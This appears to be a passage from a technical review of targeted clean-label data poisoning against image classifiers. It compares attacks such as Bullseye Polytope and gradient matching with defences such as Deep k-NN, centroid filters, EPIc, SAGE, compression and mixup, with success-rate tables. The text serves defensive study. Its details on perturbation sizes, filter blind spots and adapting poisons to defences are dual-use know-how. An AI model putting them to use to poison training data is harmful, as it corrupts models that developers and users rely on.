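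The adversaries in the theory also have unlimited computing power and can replace any example with any other, whereas a clean-label attacker has neither advantage. Finding the best attack can be hard even against a linear classifier. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether an attacker can make such a classifier mislabel a given input by changing fewer than a given number of training labels, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. The same paper reports that changing two labels among thousands of training examples could make a linear classifier label a particular handwritten 0 as a 4. A rate averaged over all inputs does not show how vulnerability differs between them.

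## How visible the poisons are and which defences stop them

Researchers call a poisoning attack stealthy if it needs few poisons, changes each image only slightly, leaves the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs intact, or gets past automatic filters. An attack can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the rotating cars experiment, Bullseye Polytope used only five poisons, but it could change each pixel by up to about 25 on the 0–255 scale, and Aghakhani and colleagues admit that the noise was noticeable.

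Aiming at many variants of the test input doesn't in itself require more poisons or larger changes to the images, because the experimenter fixes both in advance. If the task gets harder, the success rate falls instead. The attacker may still want to make up the loss by altering the images more heavily, and experiments give some idea of how much that would help.

### How small the changes can be

Aghakhani and colleagues varied the perturbation bound for five poisons aimed at one known image, with a victim who retrained only the last layer.

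| ε, 0–1 scale | ε, 0–255 scale | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 4.50 |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 33.00 |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 40.43 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 42.50 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 39.75 |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 43.25 |

The attack's success rate rises steeply as the changes to the poisons' pixel values increase to about 8 on the 0–255 scale, and is roughly flat from 13 onwards. Beyond that point, larger changes no longer bring the centre of the poisons closer to the target. Most of the remaining failures are caused by correctly labelled images near the target, and larger changes to the poisons don't remove those images.

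The researchers saw the same trend with several known views but published only the single-view figures. If the trend does hold there, the attacker in the car experiment could have reduced ε from 0.1 to 0.03 and made the distortion far less visible, while losing around ten percentage points.

Chen and colleagues used gradient matching to attack unseen views of the same cars, and found the attack's performance acceptable only from ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. Bullseye Polytope starts to work well at about the same bound, but this may be a coincidence. Its tests used a known image and a frozen network, while Chen and colleagues used unseen photographs and a victim who trained from scratch. The agreement therefore doesn't show that unseen views can be attacked with changes as small as those that work on a known view.

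When the victim trains from scratch, the success rate also keeps rising as the perturbation bound ε increases. In tests by Han and colleagues, gradient matching against one known image succeeded in 75% of trials at ε = 8, 95% at 16 and 100% at 22.

People are poor at spotting changes of this kind. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected poisons from 16 attacks. The annotators missed over 86% of the poisons with altered features and correct labels, which is close to chance. That figure can't be applied to every perturbation bound. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that the field has no clear measure of how much noise people can see.

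### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

Poisons with a wider target seem to reduce the model's accuracy slightly more. With the combined objective of Chen and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary test images fell by an average of 0.21 percentage points over four networks when the target was a single car, and by 0.54 points when it was a bird species. The loss was greater for birds on every network, perhaps because a model that misclassifies one species also misclassifies a few similar birds. On ResNet-18 the losses were 0.16 and 0.40 points, or 16 and 40 extra errors in 10,000 images, which few developers would notice.

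Generalisation can also make the attack easier to detect by testing. If the poisons affect 90% of the photographs of a car, testing the model on any labelled photograph of that car will probably reveal the error, whereas an error limited to one photograph appears only when a developer tests that photograph. This helps someone who already suspects which car is the target, such as its owner, but not a developer who doesn't know which car to test.

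### Filters that compare feature vectors

Two simple filters use the feature vectors of the training images. *Deep k-NN* finds the k nearest neighbours of each image and discards the image if its label isn't the most common one among them. A poison labelled "ship" whose feature vector lies among those of frogs should fail this test. The *centroid filter* averages the feature vectors of each class and discards the fixed share μ of the class's images that are farthest from that average.

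Aghakhani and colleagues tested Deep k-NN and the centroid filter against Bullseye Polytope, with one known target image and five poisons, which made up 1% of the 500-image fine-tuning set. Deep k-NN at k = 10 reduced the attack's success rate from 42.5% to zero and discarded about 26 images (5% of the set), 21 of them clean. The centroid filter at μ = 0.1 reduced the rate to 0.25% and discarded 50 images (10%), 45 of them clean. Both defences removed nearly all the poisons.

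The size of k matters in deep k-NN because the poisons are also neighbours of one another. At k = 1 the attack succeeded in 20.5% of trials, since a poison whose nearest neighbour is another poison passes the test. The defence caught all the poisons once k was about twice their number, when they could no longer form a majority, but the defender has to choose k without knowing that number. With ten poisons, the attack's success rate was 26.5% at k = 10 and 0.25% at k = 22.

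The centroid filter has a more basic limitation. It discards the same share of every class, but all the poisons are in one of the ten classes, so at most one discarded image in ten can be a poison. Removing five poisons means discarding at least 50 images, and removing 25 means discarding at least 250, half the set. The filter came close to this limit because it ranked images very well: almost every image it discarded from the poisoned class was a poison until none were left. Most of the clean images it discarded came from the other nine classes. With 25 poisons, discarding 40% of the data lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%.

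Deep k-NN can also fail when the poisons outnumber the correctly labelled images of the target's true class, because they can outvote those images. A target that belongs to none of the classes causes a similar problem, because no cluster of correctly labelled images surrounds it. Aghakhani and colleagues used pictures of flowers as targets for a model with no flower class. At k = 50, the attack still succeeded in 66% of trials, and stopping it completely required a k above 150, which discarded more than 70 images.

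All these tests used poisons aimed at one known image. No published study appears to have tested single-view and multi-view poisons against the same filter, and the outcome is hard to predict. The average of several views of a car may lie nearer the middle of the car class than any one view. The poisons would then be surrounded by more correctly labelled cars, and Deep k-NN would catch them more easily. If the views form separate clusters, the average may instead fall in an emptier region, where most of the poisons' neighbours are other poisons.

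### Filters for training from scratch

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) introduces a filter called EPIc, based on the finding that most poisons in a gradient-matching attack do nothing. The smallest group of poisons that could make the attack succeed on its own was only 8% of the 500 poisons when the victim trained from scratch, compared with about 90% in transfer learning. Few images can imitate the target's gradient when only small pixel changes are allowed.

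During training, the gradients of the effective poisons move away from those of their own class and towards the target's. Each poison starts from a different image and its gradient follows a different path, so for a time these gradients resemble neither those of their class nor one another. The EPIc defence repeatedly picks a set of representative examples in each class, assigns every other example to the representative with the most similar gradient, and drops any representative with no others assigned to it.

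Han and colleagues compared EPIc with other filters. The table gives their results for gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, one known target image and ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, averaged over 20 trials.

| Filter | Images removed | Poisons among them | Success rate (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95 | 94.86 |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10 | 90.07 |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40 | 89.52 |
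| EPIc | 20,174 | 60 | 5 | 87.94 |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5 | 89.86 |

EPIc removed 40% of the training set but only 12% of the poisons (60 images). Removing the same number of images at random would have caught about 200 poisons. This fits Yang and colleagues' explanation that the filter misses ineffective poisons because they cluster together, while the effective ones, about 40 here, are isolated. The result also shows that EPIc can discard many clean images.

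The accuracy column casts some doubt on the whole comparison. Deep k-NN removed less than 0.5% of the images, which should hardly affect accuracy, yet the model lost almost five percentage points. Something else about the retraining probably differed, and that could have weakened the attack too. Alternatively, the 39 poisons that Deep k-NN removed may have included most of the effective ones. The paper doesn't show which explanation is right.

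SAGE, Han and colleagues' own method, found by far the most poisons. It compares each training image with 22 verified examples, 20 clean and two poisoned, and removes the image if it is more similar to the poisoned examples than to the clean ones. The defender must therefore find two poisons first, which is difficult if trained inspectors miss most of them.

SAGE might find multi-view poisons aimed at one object just as easily, since it searches for images that resemble known poisons and doesn't require the target's identity. A statistical test in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) also detected gradient-matching poisons, including some from failed attacks, but again each attack targeted one fixed image.

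### Compressing the training images

A defender can also leave every image in the training set and try to destroy the small pixel changes. Chen and colleagues tested three such methods against their multi-view car attack on ResNet-18, with ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale. They measured success on unseen photographs.

| Processing | Success rate (%) | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
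| None | 90.13 | 91.99 | – |
| Gaussian blur | 90.02 | 91.92 | 0.07 |
| JPEG compression | 0.07 | 83.60 | 8.39 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 2.48 | 89.28 | 2.71 |

The blur result provides almost no evidence about whether blurring works as a defence. The filter had a standard deviation of 0.1. If that is in pixels, as is usual, the filter gives an adjacent pixel about e⁻⁵⁰ of the weight it gives the pixel itself, so the images would have been practically unchanged. A visible blur might work much better, with some loss of accuracy.

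The other two settings were severe. The JPEG quality factor was 10, on a scale that normally runs to 100. The bit depth was 2, which leaves four brightness levels for each colour. If the levels are evenly spaced, they are 85 apart on the 0–255 scale, so rounding to the nearest level erases most changes of 16. If brightness values are evenly spread, such a change would move about a fifth of the pixels to the next level, a jump of 85, and have no effect on the rest. This destroys the pattern the attacker optimised.

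Bit-depth reduction is the better defence here, since it stops nearly all of the attack with a third of the accuracy loss that compression causes. Milder compression might be better than either, but the attacker in this experiment hadn't prepared for either method. In the Shadowcast experiments on vision-language models, attackers who allowed for JPEG compression when crafting their poisons did better in all four tasks. An attacker who expected bit-depth reduction could try the same approach, although rounding to four levels leaves much less room for subtle changes.

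### Training that limits what a poison can do

Mixing training images weakens the poisons more gently. *Mixup* trains the model on blends of two images and their labels, which multiplies any change to a poison's pixels by the poison's share of the blend. With equal shares, a pixel change of 16 becomes 8 in a blend of two images and 4 in a blend of four.

*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) found that mixup was the best defence against gradient matching among the augmentations that kept accuracy intact. *DP-InstaHide* (2021), however, found that the attack withstood mixing two images fairly well, while mixing four was a strong defence when the attacker didn't expect it. Against an attacker who adapted to the defence, the best method was MaxUp, which alters each image in four random ways and trains on the version with the highest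 loss. Both papers averaged their main results over only 20 trials, and the earlier one drew a single random target image per trial.

Differentially private training clips each gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) warns that this often greatly reduces accuracy.

The car attack of Chen and colleagues matches the length of the target's gradient as well as its direction. Clipping with a low enough limit removes the extra length and leaves only the direction, so their objective should lose much of its advantage over the ordinary cosine objective. The poisons could still act together, because 500 short gradients in a similar direction can add up to a long one.

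Another defence is to craft new poisons during training and teach the model to resist them. Yang and colleagues report that EPIc is 6.9 times as fast, with similar accuracy and attack success.

### Several copies of the test photograph

A developer could also classify several cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the test photograph and combine the answers. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) showed that this consistently helps against *adversarial examples*, test images that an attacker has altered to fool a normally trained model. The method caused almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. A search found no test of it against targeted poisons.

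Classifying cropped or recoloured copies of the test image is probably less effective against poisoning than against adversarial examples. In an adversarial example, the attacker has altered the test image itself, and cropping or recolouring can disrupt those alterations. A poisoned model misclassifies an unaltered photograph, so the image contains no adversarial pattern to disrupt. The copies can help only if the error is confined to inputs very close to the original.

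Multi-view crafting makes that less likely. As a rough illustration, suppose the developer takes a majority vote over five copies and the model errs on each independently. If the model gives the attacker's answer for 30% of copies, the vote produces that answer 16% of the time. If it does so for 90% of copies, the figure rises to 99%. In practice, errors on copies of the same photograph are far from independent, so voting would change the attack's success rate less in both cases, but it could still make an attack that generalises well more reliable.

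*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes backdoor checks based on a similar idea. They add noise or blur to the input, or cover part of it, and look for predictions that remain unusually stable. These checks are meant for inputs that contain a trigger, and a photograph of the target car has none.

### Predicting which inputs are vulnerable

A defender with limited time should protect the inputs that are easiest to attack. Xu and colleagues found that average success rates hide large differences between targets, and they tried to predict those differences from clean models alone.

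The main measure, *ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA), is the share of correct predictions that clean models make for an input throughout several training runs. An input that the models learn early and keep getting right has an EPA close to 1. A related score replaces the true label with the one the models predict most often, so the defender doesn't need to know the true label.

Neither score takes the adversarial class into account. For that, Xu and colleagues define the *poisoning distance* δ. Let θ be the weights of a clean model and g the gradient of its loss on the input, labelled with the adversarial class. Then δ is the smallest m for which a model with weights

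θ − m·g

gives the attacker's answer. A small δ means that a small push in the most direct direction is enough. They also compute a lower bound on the poison budget an attacker would need.

The gradient-matching experiment used the 50 plane images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest, and repeated the test on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. High-EPA images were much harder to poison. Bullseye Polytope showed the same pattern in transfer learning, succeeding on 49.8% of high-EPA images and 94.7% of low-EPA ones.

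Using more poisons didn't close the gap between hard and easy target images. In a test with ten images of each kind, gradient matching succeeded 63.8% of the time on the hard images with a poison budget of 1%, and 72.5% of the time with a budget of 5%. On the easy images, it succeeded 70% of the time with a budget of only 0.1%. So for some targets, an attacker can't make up for the difficulty by accepting a more visible attack.

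The finished model's confidence could not replace EPA as a predictor of the attack's success. In one comparison, clean models were more than 99.8% confident on average about both groups of plane photographs, but the attack succeeded on 46.8% of the high-EPA group and 90.5% of the low-EPA group. The models had been right about the high-EPA group more consistently during training.

EPA works much better at the extremes than in between. Among 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with the success rate was only −0.144 for gradient matching, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope it was −0.511, or about 26%. On TinyImageNet, EPA didn't predict difficulty consistently, and in some cases the low-EPA images were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images per class. The poisoning distance δ ranked adversarial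 classes fairly well. In eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the average δ was larger for the wrong label that was hardest to induce than for the easiest.

Researchers could make these measurements for each view of one object. A car that clean models always recognise from the side but often mistake from behind would probably be easier to poison from behind. An average success rate of 50% might then mean the attack always works from half the angles and never from the rest. Neither Aghakhani and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report EPA for their car photographs. The poor results on TinyImageNet are also a reason for caution with pictures from a different collection.

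An attacker could use the same scores to choose known views, favouring the angles that clean models recognise best, since models may misclassify the others with little poisoning. A defender could photograph the car from the angles that clean models recognise worst and add those pictures to the training set with the right label. Bullseye Polytope mostly fails when correctly labelled images lie close to the target, so a few well-chosen photographs might protect the car better than many random ones.
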